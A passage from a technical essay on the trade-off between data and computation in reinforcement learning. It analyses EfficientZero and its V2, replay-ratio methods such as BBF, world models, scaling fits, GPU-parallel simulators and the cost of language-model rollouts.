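Removing the consistency loss hurts EfficientZero by far the most, leaving only a small part of its lead over MuZero. The changes also depend on one another. In Road Runner, the full agent scored 17,751 and MuZero 2,500. Removing only the consistency loss cut the score to 2,700, and removing only the value prefix cut it to 3,010, so neither does much in that game without the other.

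In some games the agent scored higher with one of the changes removed. Its score rose from 83,940 to 106,090 in Crazy Climber without the value prefix, and from 149 to 256 in Amidar without the correction. Some of this is chance, because scores vary a lot between training runs. In Asterix, the full agent's three runs scored 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220.

Ye and colleagues expect the changes to matter less when data is plentiful. They found that the consistency loss still speeds up training, but that the value prefix helps mainly early on, and they consider the off-policy correction unnecessary. The ablation table gives scores only for 100,000 steps. Without knowing how many more steps each reduced version would have needed to catch up, nobody can calculate factors like those Wu gave for KataGo.

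A further test on eight games separated the two parts of the off-policy correction. With the shorter horizon but no new search for the value, scores were close to the full agent's in six games and clearly lower in Pong and Seaquest. With the new search but a fixed horizon, the score fell from 15,268 to 7,945 in Q*bert and from 10,238 to 4,772 in Up'n Down. The shorter horizon takes no extra computation, while the new search accounts for half of the agent's searching, as calculated below. A designer short of compute could drop the new search and keep most of the benefit, at least on these eight games.

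### The computation behind two hours of play

EfficientZero makes 120,000 network updates, each on 256 examples. It plays during the first 100,000 updates and spends the last 20,000 training on stored data. Each example covers six positions, the starting one and five more. The agent searches 99% of these positions again to get new policy targets, with 50 playouts per search, and it runs a separate search for every value target.

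| Work | Calculation | Playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing moves | 100,000 × 50 | 5 million |
| New policy targets | 120,000 × 256 × 6 × 0.99 × 50 | 9.1 billion |
| New value targets | 120,000 × 256 × 6 × 50 | 9.2 billion |

Repeated searches therefore take more than 3,600 times as many playouts as play does. The last row is consistent with the paper's main text, where Ye and colleagues write that the correction doubles the computation for repeated searches. They add that this does not slow training, because the searches run in parallel with the learner. That is true of elapsed time if there is spare hardware, but the computation for the searches still doubles.

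The number of updates needs checking, because one version of the appendix gives 220,000. The supplement that Ye and colleagues published with the conference paper gives 120,000, and the training curves in both versions end at 120,000. With 220,000 updates, both kinds of repeated search would take 83% more playouts.

Each playout in EfficientZero takes little computation because Ye and colleagues cut the dynamics network from MuZero's 16 residual blocks to one. They found that a small network was good enough for so little data. A rough count from the published layer sizes suggests that running the representation network once takes as much arithmetic as 12 to 16 playouts. That network runs once per search and once for each picture that the consistency loss needs. On that basis, repeated searches account for about 85% of the arithmetic in a training run, the learner for about 15%, and choosing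 moves for about 0.02%.

EfficientZero's generation share, as defined earlier, is about 0.0002, compared with at least 0.98 for AlphaZero. Learning the same games from 10,000 steps with the same number of updates would therefore take almost as much computation as before.

Much of the searching is repetitive. The agent searches each of the 100,000 stored positions about 1,800 times on average for policy targets alone, usually with a network that has changed little since the last search. A value search often examines the same position as a policy search for the same example. Sharing results within an example would reduce its 12 searches to between 8 and 11, depending on the horizon. Searching the whole buffer only at intervals, as Xuan and colleagues do in ReZero, would save far more. One pass over the buffer takes 5 million playouts, so 100 passes would take 500 million.

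Ye and colleagues report that training on one game takes seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. If that includes both sets of searches, each GPU ran about 180,000 playouts a second, three times the rate of Braun's chess program on its tuned machine. That is plausible for so small a model. The whole benchmark, with one run per game, takes 728 GPU-hours. *EfficientZero Remastered*, a set of independently retrained models, gives the cost as about $50 per model. Braun's chess run cost nearly the same, $43.20, but produced 209 million positions, so EfficientZero cost about 2,400 times as much per recorded step.

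The original MuZero used 5 billion steps per Atari game, 50,000 times as many as EfficientZero. It trained on 40 TPUs for 12 hours, or 480 TPU-hours. (The 40 is DeepMind's figure; Ye and colleagues give 64.) EfficientZero used about one-seventeenth as many chip-hours. The chips are different and MuZero's scores were far higher, so this ratio doesn't measure a gain in compute efficiency. Still, a 50,000-fold cut in samples can bring a far smaller cut in chip-hours when the agent repeatedly searches its old positions.

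EfficientZero may not have used less computation than DQN. DQN does no search, so choosing moves for 50 million steps took about 50 million network evaluations. If it also made one update on 32 examples every four steps, a common setting, it trained on 400 million examples, which at three evaluations each would add 1.2 billion. EfficientZero's repeated searches took 18 billion playouts. These counts are not directly comparable because the two networks differ. But for computation to have fallen 500-fold, as the data did, a playout would have to take about 1/7,000 of the arithmetic of one pass through DQN's network, which is itself small.

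### EfficientZero V2

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the agent for continuous control tasks, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces at a robot's joints. The first EfficientZero could handle such tasks only by allowing five settings for each number, which gives 15,625 possible actions for six joints. Ye and colleagues tested it on only three simple control tasks. Two of V2's changes, to the search and to the value target, also reduce its computation on Atari.

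V2 replaces the usual search with Gumbel search, which can produce a useful policy target from few playouts. On Atari it uses 16 playouts instead of 50. For continuous control it uses 32 and starts by sampling 16 possible actions. Some come from the agent's current policy, a bell curve over each number, and the rest from a flatter version of that curve, so that the search also considers actions the policy would rarely pick. The search then chooses the action $a^*$ with the highest value $q$. If $A_1$ is the set of actions that came from the policy $p$,

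$$q(s, a^*) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_1} q(s,a) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[q(s,a)\big] \quad \text{as } |A_1| \to \infty$$

The inequality holds because the best member of a set is at least as good as the average of any part of it. The chosen action is therefore at least as good as the policy's average action when the sample is large and the values are correct. With at most 16 actions and values from a learned model, this tends to hold but is not guaranteed.

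The new value target comes from the same search as the policy target. Each playout $n$ follows a path of $H(n)$ steps through the model and gives one estimate of the starting position's value. V2 averages the estimates from all $N$ playouts:

$$\hat{V}_S(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \left[\; \sum_{t=0}^{H(n)-1} \gamma^{t}\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^{H(n)}\, \hat{V}\big(\hat{s}_{H(n)}\big) \right]$$

(The paper prints the inner sum's upper limit as $H(n)$, which would count one reward too many.) This target contains no real rewards, so an old agent's moves cannot distort it, but its accuracy depends on the model's. V2 therefore uses the target based on several real rewards for all samples during the first 40,000 updates, to give the model time to improve. After that, it keeps this target for the newest 20,000 samples in the buffer and uses the search value for older ones.

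Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error of the search value, and this bound shrinks as the number of playouts grows. In the proof, they treat the errors of different playouts as tending to cancel out. But all the playouts use the same model, so they are likely to share its errors, and averaging more of them would then help less than the bound implies.

Ablations on three Atari games support the mixed target. When the target used real rewards throughout, scores fell from 61,810 to 26,023 on Asterix, from 16,058 to 9,463 on Q*bert and from 15,224 to 13,726 on Up'n Down.

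On Atari 100k, Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 for EfficientZero V2. The individual game scores in the same table give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23, so some of the printed numbers must be wrong or come from different runs. Either way, the mean and median are higher than the first version's 1.943 and 1.090. V2 beat the human tester in 15 games, the first version's 14 plus Bank Heist. It did no better than the first version in Private Eye, and it scored zero in Freeway, the same as random play.

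V2 makes one update per environment step, again on 256 examples. If it searches six positions for each example, it runs about 2.5 billion playouts over 100,000 updates, compared with 18 billion for the first version. Total computation probably fell only about threefold, because each search still runs the representation network once and training takes about the same computation per example. V2 therefore scored higher with the same number of samples and less computation, whereas Reanalyse saves samples by searching more.

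For continuous control, Wang and colleagues trained V2 on two versions of each of 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. In one version, the agent receives exact measurements such as joint angles and has a budget of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task's difficulty. In the other, it receives only camera pictures and gets twice as many steps. The maximum score is 1,000. From pictures, V2 averaged 726, against 499 for DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that also learns a model. From measurements, it averaged 723, slightly behind the 741 of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned model.

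The search made the largest difference where an action consists of many numbers. In Quadruped Walk with measurements as input, V2 scored 926, but only 255 when Wang and colleagues replaced its search with an older sampling search, even though the older search used 50 playouts and V2's used 32. V2's lead over its rivals narrowed as they gave all the methods more data.

To choose one action in Walker Run, a task with a simulated two-legged robot, TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 future states, while V2 predicts 32. Wang and colleagues measured 36 billion arithmetic operations per decision for TD-MPC2 and 47 million for V2, a factor of about 770. A robot with a small on-board computer would get nearly all of that reduction when choosing actions. But training time differed by only 18%, with 100,000 steps taking 3.3 hours for TD-MPC2 and 2.7 hours for V2 on the same eight-GPU server.

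## Training longer on the same data: replay ratio, network size and world models

EfficientZero learns more from each stored position by searching it again, which takes billions of playouts. An agent can also train for longer on its recorded data, without search or a learned model. The replay ratio, the number of updates per environment step, controls how much it trains. Raising the ratio reduces the number of samples needed until the network starts to overfit its old data, and several methods now allow higher ratios before that happens.

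### Rainbow with more updates

Rainbow, like DQN, which it extends, learns *Q-values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Standard Rainbow makes one update on 32 stored samples after every four steps, so its replay ratio is 0.25 and it uses each sample about eight times.

Kaiser and colleagues found that SimPLe did much better than Rainbow after 100,000 steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, reversed that result mostly by changing Rainbow's settings. They updated the network after every step, used 20 real rewards in the value target instead of three, and started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It trained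 on 3.2 million replayed samples, about a fifth as many as SimPLe drew from its model. Reading a sample from memory also takes much less computation than predicting a video frame.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, raised Rainbow's replay ratio to 8, which is 32 times the standard setting. This agent and SimPLe each scored higher than the other in 13 of the 26 games. Rainbow finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, compared with more than three weeks for SimPLe. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest gain in data efficiency, Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe 16.7.

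Kielak concludes that SimPLe's advantage came from extra updates, not from its model. The scores support this only in part. By Kielak's figures for individual games, Rainbow's median human-normalised score was 0.20 and SimPLe's 0.10, but SimPLe had the higher mean, 0.37 against 0.29. In Crazy Climber it scored nearly three times as much as Rainbow. (The earlier figure of 0.144 for SimPLe's median rests on different human testers. In Ms. Pac-Man, Kielak's reference score is 15,693 and the other is 6,952.)

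A second test used DQN and 2.5 million steps. Episodic Backward Update, which passes rewards back through whole episodes, had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN with a replay ratio of 1 in only 14.

If training on a sample takes three times as much computation as one network evaluation, standard Rainbow uses the equivalent of 25 evaluations per step, one to choose the action and 24 for training. At a replay ratio of 8 it uses 769, or 31 times as many. Kielak reports that in games like Pong and Hero, extra updates cut the data needed to 5–10% of the usual amount. If that holds at a ratio of 8, the agent is 10 to 20 times as sample-efficient but uses 1.5 to 3 times as much computation overall. Dorner attributes the two retuned agents to renewed interest in small budgets, not new ideas.

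### Why extra updates stop helping

Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target that the agent partly computes for itself:

$$r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent would now take there, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly changing copy of the network. The difference between this target and $Q(s,a)$ is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. Errors in $\bar{Q}$ enter the targets, so extra updates can make the network fit its own errors more closely.

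Agents also train far more often on early samples than on late ones. If Kielak's agent sampled its data uniformly, by the end of the run it would have trained about 410 times on each of its first 20,000 steps, but only about 27 times on step 90,000. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in which an agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps. The agent then collected new data in the normal way but never properly recovered.

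Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured two effects of a high replay ratio on simulated robots. The first was overfitting, which they measured by comparing the TD error on random stored samples with the error on the 16 newest ones. The gap grew with the replay ratio, and smaller batches reduced it because the network saw each sample less often. The second was *plasticity loss*, in which a network becomes less able to fit new targets after many updates. Growing weights are a common sign of this, and a lower learning rate kept them smaller. The best batch size and learning rate therefore both fall as the replay ratio rises. A team that raises the ratio without retuning them will underestimate what extra updates can do.

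The effect of batch size also depends on network size. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that larger batches reduced training error for networks of every size. On held-out data, however, larger batches increased the error of small networks and, up to a point, reduced that of large ones. To find the cause, the researchers trained a second network alongside the first, solely to fit the first one's targets. Even a large second network did badly on held-out data when a small network supplied the targets, while a small second network did reasonably well with targets from a large one. The small networks' higher held-out error therefore came mainly from poor targets rather than a lack of capacity to fit them.

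Designers have several remedies besides smaller batches and lower learning rates:

- **Periodic resets** give some or all of the network new random weights but keep the replay buffer. The score drops at first, then recovers quickly because the new network trains on everything collected so far, including data from a better agent than the one that started the run.
- **Regularisation** limits how far the weights or the signals inside the network can grow. Weight decay and layer normalisation are common forms.
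- **Data augmentation** shifts or otherwise alters each stored picture slightly, so the network rarely sees exactly the same input twice. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) cites two methods, RAD and DrQ, that improved data efficiency considerably in this way.
- **Self-predictive targets** train the network to predict its own future hidden states, as EfficientZero's consistency loss does.

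### SR-SPR and BBF

SPR (Self-Predictive Representations) adds self-prediction and data augmentation to Rainbow. With two updates per step, it reached a median of 0.415 on Atari 100k. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added periodic resets, which let them raise the replay ratio to 16. Each reset gives the last layers of their agent, SR-SPR, new random weights. It moves the earlier layers, which process the image, only partway towards random values, so they keep some of what they have learned. SR-SPR reached a median of 0.685 and a mean of 1.272.

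At 16 updates per step, SR-SPR makes up to 1.6 million updates in 100,000 steps, eight times as many as SPR. Its network is still small, with the same three convolutional layers as DQN. Enlarging such a network without other changes often makes training worse or causes it to diverge.

BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023), combines a larger network with fewer updates. It starts from SR-SPR and makes these changes:

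1. It replaces the small network with a 15-layer residual one and makes each layer four times as wide.
2. It halves the replay ratio to 8, still with 32 samples per update.
3. It resets the early layers more strongly, moving them 50% of the way towards random values instead of 20%.
4. After each reset, it first counts ten real rewards in the value target and reduces the number to three over the next 10,000 updates. Long targets help a new network learn quickly, but they depend more on what an old agent did.
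5. Over the same period, it raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent learns about near rewards before distant ones.
6. It adds weight decay to keep the larger network from overfitting.

BBF's median score was 0.917 and its mean was 2.247. Its designers prefer the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, because a few games cannot dominate it. BBF scored 1.045 on that measure, and SR-SPR scored 0.632.

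Schwarzer and colleagues measured computation in A100 GPU hours per game. BBF improved on SR-SPR with no more samples and nearly the same GPU time. It reached an interquartile mean similar to EfficientZero's in no more than a quarter of the GPU time. Its gain over standard Rainbow took much more computation, because BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step and each update takes more arithmetic.

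BBF makes about 800,000 updates on 32 samples each, or 26 million training examples, and chooses each action with a single network evaluation. EfficientZero trains on a similar number of starting positions, about 31 million, but it spends most of its computation on the searches that produce their training targets. Like EfficientZero, BBF spends almost none of its computation generating experience, so a faster Atari emulator would speed it up very little.

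### Training inside a world model

A *world model* is a learned model that an agent uses as a practice environment. SimPLe was an early example on Atari. The best-known later ones are the Dreamer agents, which practise on compact hidden states instead of full pictures. A Dreamer agent trains in four stages, which it repeats throughout the run:

1. It takes sequences of real steps from the replay buffer and trains the model to predict rewards and the next hidden state, and to redraw the picture.
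2. From each of those real steps, it lets the current policy choose actions and the model predict what follows, usually for 15 steps.
3. It trains a value network on the predicted rewards, and trains the policy to choose actions that lead to higher returns.
4. It plays more of the real game with the new policy and stores the result.

MuZero searches its model before each move, while Dreamer uses its model only in training and picks actions directly from its policy. Dreamer therefore needs little computation to act but a lot to train. A typical DreamerV3 batch has 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps in total. Imagining 15 steps from each of these gives 15,360 imagined steps per update. Counts of environment steps exclude them, but each one takes a pass through the model and the policy, so an accurate estimate of training compute has to include them.

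Whether an agent learns more from imagined steps than from replay depends on how it uses them. van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a perfect model, queried only on states and actions already in the buffer, would return exactly what the buffer holds, and an imperfect model would return something worse. An imperfect model can also lead to states that the agent never samples, so its value estimates for them are never corrected. They prove that learning can then diverge even where uniform replay is stable.

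They tested this in a small maze of four rooms. Learning from one-step predictions was slower than learning from replay, and it never reached the best policy when the agent was moved at random on 20% of steps. Using the model to look ahead before each move helped, and looking further ahead helped more. When the model is used this way, a wrong prediction leads only to a bad move, and the real outcome then helps correct the model.

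Dreamer's current policy can try actions that no earlier version took and follow them for several steps, which is impossible with replay. But errors can accumulate over those steps, so Wang and colleagues suggest that 15 may be too many. Their agent, EfficientZero V2, outscored DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with small budgets.

More accurate world models usually take more computation per imagined step. IRIS, a transformer world model, represents each frame by 16 symbols and predicts them one after another. DIAMOND, from *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso and colleagues, 2024), generates each frame with a diffusion model, starting from random noise and removing it in three stages, each of which takes one pass through an image network. It keeps small details, such as a distant ball or enemy, that a compressed state may lose. Training DIAMOND on one game took 2.9 days on a consumer GPU.

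### Scores on Atari 100k

World models have continued to improve. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, report a mean of 1.62 for TWISTER, which trains its model to recognise future states as well as predict the next one. The table compares TWISTER with earlier agents on the same 26 games.

| Agent | Year | Mean score | Main computation per game | Source |
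|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, replay ratio 8 | 2020 | 0.26 | up to 24 hours on eight processor cores | Kielak |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | 1.27 | up to 1.6 million updates, small network | D'Oro and colleagues |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | about 800,000 updates, large network | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.46 | about 70 hours on one RTX 4090 GPU | Alonso and colleagues |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | about 2.5 billion playouts (estimated above) | Wang and colleagues |
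| TWISTER | 2025 | 1.62 | practice inside a transformer model | Burchi and Timofte |

The scores are broadly comparable, since all six agents had 100,000 steps per game and the figures use the same kind of normalisation, but small differences mean little. For example, EfficientZero V2's lead over BBF in mean score is smaller than the gap between its printed mean and the mean calculated from its individual game scores. Its lead in median score is larger, at 1.286 to BBF's 0.917.

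Readers cannot rank the agents by the computation column, because updates of BBF's network, playouts and hours on a particular GPU are different units. Converting between them requires timing the agents on the same machine, so the comparison of BBF, SR-SPR and EfficientZero in A100 hours is more useful. EfficientZero V2 also searches when it plays the test games, while the other agents do not, which matters to anyone who has to run the finished agent.

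### Data and computation at a fixed score

Atari 100k fixes the number of steps and compares scores. To learn what a sample is worth in computation, a researcher has to fix the score and vary the replay ratio. Rybkin and colleagues did this on 12 simulated robot tasks with three algorithms that learn Q-values. They fitted the number of steps $D$ needed to reach a given score as

$$D(\sigma) = D^{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

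where $\sigma$ is the replay ratio, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the runs. $D^{\min}$ is the number of steps the agent would need however many updates it made. The computation is

$$C(\sigma) = 10\, N\, B(\sigma)\, \sigma\, D(\sigma)$$

with $N$ the number of weights in the network and $B(\sigma)$ the best batch size for that ratio. The factor of 10 counts arithmetic operations per weight and sample: two for each of three forward passes and four for the backward pass.

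For seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the fit was

$$D = D^{\min}\left(1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.45}\right)^{-0.74}\right), \qquad B = \beta_B\, \sigma^{-0.47}$$

In Cheetah Run, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, $D^{\min}$ is 350,000 steps, $\beta_B$ is 564.9 and the network has 4.92 million weights. At a replay ratio of 4, the bracket comes to 1.199, which gives 419,000 steps. The same calculation gives the other rows:

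| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Batch size | Computation (10¹⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544,000 | 565 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 466,000 | 408 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 419,000 | 294 | 2.43 |
| 8 | 392,000 | 213 | 3.28 |

Going from one update per step to four saves 23% of the steps and takes 61% more computation. Going from four to eight saves only another 7% of the steps and takes 35% more. Computation grows more slowly than the number of updates per step because the best batch size falls. In this fit, the agent would need 350,000 steps even with unlimited updates, so more replay can make it at most 1.55 times as sample-efficient as it is at one update per step.

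The trade-off is better on the four tasks from OpenAI Gym, another set of simulated robots. There the fitted constants are 4.02 and −0.69 in place of 0.45 and −0.74, and the batch exponent is −0.33. Raising the replay ratio from 1 to 8 cuts the steps by a factor of 2.2 and increases computation by a factor of 1.8. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves 31% of the steps for only 10% more computation. An agent that makes very few updates may therefore waste samples without saving much computation.

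These formulas were fitted to measurements rather than derived from a theory of learning. They come from robot tasks with fairly small networks, and the constants differ between benchmarks, so they are not a sound basis for predicting results on Atari. Rybkin and colleagues left some replay ratios out of the fit and report that the formulas predicted the results at those ratios well.

Fu and colleagues extended the formula to include the size of the network:

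$$D(\sigma, N) = D^{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Each of the last two terms shrinks as its input grows, so increasing only one input leaves the other term as the bottleneck. On four tasks, with the same amount of computation and the same target score, raising only the replay ratio needed 26% more data on average than the best mix, and enlarging only the network needed 11% more. The researchers recommend starting with a larger network and a mild increase in the replay ratio, which is close to what BBF does. A larger network also suits parallel hardware better than extra updates, which have to run one after another.

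The fit was off by 10% on average for the settings it was fitted to, and by 18% for larger networks and higher replay ratios. Its measure of computation also leaves out the batch size. Larger networks work best with larger batches, so the measure understates how much extra arithmetic they need. The formula that includes the batch size $B$ is safer for estimating total operations.

The best replay ratio then depends on how long a step takes to collect. Both teams combine compute and data as $C + \delta D$, where $\delta$ is the number of operations the hardware could do in the time it takes to collect one step. With $\delta = 10^{10}$, the value Rybkin and colleagues use for these tasks, a ratio of 1 gives the lowest total in the Cheetah Run table, $2.05 \times 10^{16}$. With $\delta = 10^{11}$, the value Fu and colleagues use for the same task, a ratio of 2 gives the lowest total, $6.5 \times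 10^{16}$, and the total for a ratio of 4 is only slightly higher.

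## When samples are almost free and when they are dear: fast simulators and language-model rollouts

The time it takes to collect a step varies widely between kinds of training, so the best replay ratio does too. A modern simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once on one GPU, so each step takes almost no time to collect. A language model has to generate each sample, which often takes longer than learning from it.

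### Atari frames become cheap

The largest number of frames per Atari game used to train a published agent rose from 200 million for DQN in 2015 to 90 billion about five years later. Dorner estimates that this number doubled roughly every seven months. Meanwhile, training time fell. Ape-X and R2D2, in the table below, are based on DQN and collect experience on many machines at once.

| Agent | Year | Frames per game | Training time | Frames per second |
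|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 240 |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 53,000 |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 87,000 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 463,000 |

MuZero used frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN, mostly because it had more and better hardware. Ape-X and R2D2 each ran on hundreds of processor cores and one GPU. MuZero finished training 19 times sooner than DQN but used more chip time. It took 480 TPU-hours, while DQN's 9.5 days on a single chip would be 228 chip-hours.

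Simulated frames cost little by 2019. Dorner cites a system from that year that processed a billion frames of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, for $25.

### Thousands of copies on one GPU

Atari emulators normally run on CPUs, so frames and actions have to be copied between the CPU and the GPU at every step. Some newer simulators run on the GPU itself. They store the states of thousands of copies of the environment in one large array and apply each rule to all of them at once. The network then chooses actions for every copy in a single batch, and the next step begins without any data leaving the GPU.

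A replay buffer fits badly into this arrangement because it uses a lot of GPU memory. In Craftax, an adventure game built for GPUs, one observation is about 8,000 numbers. At four bytes a number, a million stored observations would take up about 32 GB.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed the buffer in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their agent, PQN (parallelised Q-network), plays many copies of a game for a short stretch, trains on those steps and discards them. It also drops the slowly changing copy of the network that keeps DQN's targets stable, and uses *layer normalisation* instead. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their size stays bounded whatever the input. Gallici and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the updates converge if the layer is wide enough and a mild penalty keeps the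 weights small.

PQN computes its targets backwards from the end of each stretch:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big]$$

The target is one real reward plus the network's own estimate when $\lambda = 0$, and it uses every real reward to the end of the stretch when $\lambda = 1$. A value of 0.65 worked best on Atari. EfficientZero had to shorten its targets as its data aged, but PQN doesn't because its data is always recent.

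On ten Atari games that together predict the median over all 57, PQN trained in one hour and PPO in two and a half, and PQN scored higher. It also beat two improved versions of DQN on the same number of frames, with 780,000 updates against their 12.5 million. (A sixteenth of the updates means a sixteenth of the training arithmetic only if the networks and batches are the same size.)

Over all 57 games, PQN needed another 100 million frames, or half an hour, to match Rainbow's median score. That brought its total to about 300 million frames and 1.5 hours, compared with 200 million frames and about three days per game for Rainbow. The paper's claim that PQN is 50 times faster refers to elapsed time (72 hours divided by 1.5 is 48), and PQN used about 50% more frames to achieve it. In the abstract, the speed comes "without sacrificing sample efficiency", but according to the main text, Rainbow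 is slightly more sample-efficient.

Gallici and colleagues also tested PQN with a replay buffer of a million steps, held on the GPU. It reached the same final score but took about six times as long, probably because the program was constantly reading from random places in 30 GB of memory. A count of arithmetic operations would not include the time spent reading memory.

### How much to reuse when steps are cheap

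PPO, the usual algorithm for simulated robots, learns on-policy, so it discards each batch of experience after a few updates. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares PPO, running 2,048 copies of the simulator, with TD-MPC2 and the common off-policy method SAC (soft actor-critic). PPO needed more steps but often reached high scores in less time, most clearly in Cheetah Run and in a task where a robot finger spins an object. TD-MPC2 and SAC ran in their default settings, so the result reflects PPO's parallel simulation as much as differences between the algorithms.

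Off-policy methods can also run on many copies of a simulator. FastTD3 (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) typically makes two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 steps, on batches of 32,768 samples. On one A100 GPU with 16 processor cores, it solved a range of humanoid-robot tasks in under three hours. State-of-the-art algorithms had failed at many tasks in the same benchmark after 48 hours. More updates per step made FastTD3 more sample-efficient but lengthened its training. Later that year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reported results for FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC on a single RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

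Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, set the amount of reuse according to the speed of the simulator:

| Setting | GPU simulators | Ordinary simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 1,024 | 1 |
| Updates per step | 2 per 1,024 steps | 1 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 512 |
| Average uses of each step | 4 | 512 |

If each training sample counts as three evaluations, the learner does the equivalent of 12 evaluations per step in the first column and more than 1,500 in the second. Kim and colleagues also found that fewer updates, larger batches and larger networks all shortened training when simulators were fast.

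FlashSAC ran for 50 million steps on these simulators and PPO for 200 million, so FlashSAC used a quarter of the samples. It used about a third of the computation, because each of its steps took about a third more computation than a PPO step. FlashSAC still did clearly better than PPO on robots with many joints and slightly better on simpler ones.

Both step counts are fixed budgets, but Kim and colleagues also timed how long each method took to reach a similar ability on a real humanoid. For walking on flat ground, FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of simulated training and PPO about three hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed four hours and PPO nearly 20. Even when steps take almost no compute to generate, training on each one a few times can be faster than training only on new ones.

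Small differences in running time matter less than what the agent learns in that time. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that its method took 22.3 hours for nine tasks on an RTX 4090, compared with 20.2 for FastTD3, but reached better final performance. In *WarpSAC* (2026), an agent finished 50 million steps about as fast as FlashSAC on four tasks and scored higher on one of them.

Some simulators are slow even on good hardware, because simulating complicated contacts between objects and rendering camera images both take a lot of computation. For tasks with camera input, Kim and colleagues went back to one update per step.

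### Language models have to write their own samples

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes out its reasoning and an answer, which together are called a *rollout*. A checking program then gives a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in Go, thousands of actions may lead to a single result. In the cost formula, the simulator term $e$ is close to zero for a maths problem, but every token takes a pass through a network with billions of weights.

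A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

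Generating a token takes one forward pass, and training on it takes the equivalent of at least three, so if a model trains once on everything it writes, generation should account for at most 25% of the arithmetic. Its measured share of the time is much higher. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey methods for making generation more efficient and add their own measurements. The table lists these with figures from four papers on faster training: *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SRT* (2026), *RollPacker* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025).

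| Source | Training run | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | prompts from a commercial service | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same, with longer reasoning | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | model with 7 billion weights | 64% |
| *SRT* | model with 1.5 billion weights, average of four algorithms | 65% |
| *RollPacker* | answers graded by another language model | 71% |
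| *History Rhymes* | code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | maths, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Memory reads explain much of the gap. To write each token, a GPU must read the model's weights and its stored results for the earlier tokens, and it cannot start the next token until that one is finished. In training, the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. In Braun's chess program, by contrast, it was training that took more machine time than its arithmetic suggested.

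Waiting for the slowest answers explains some of the rest. In one training step described in *EfficientRollout*, half of the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. For the last 93 seconds, about three-quarters of the total, the hardware was working on at most 1% of the answers.

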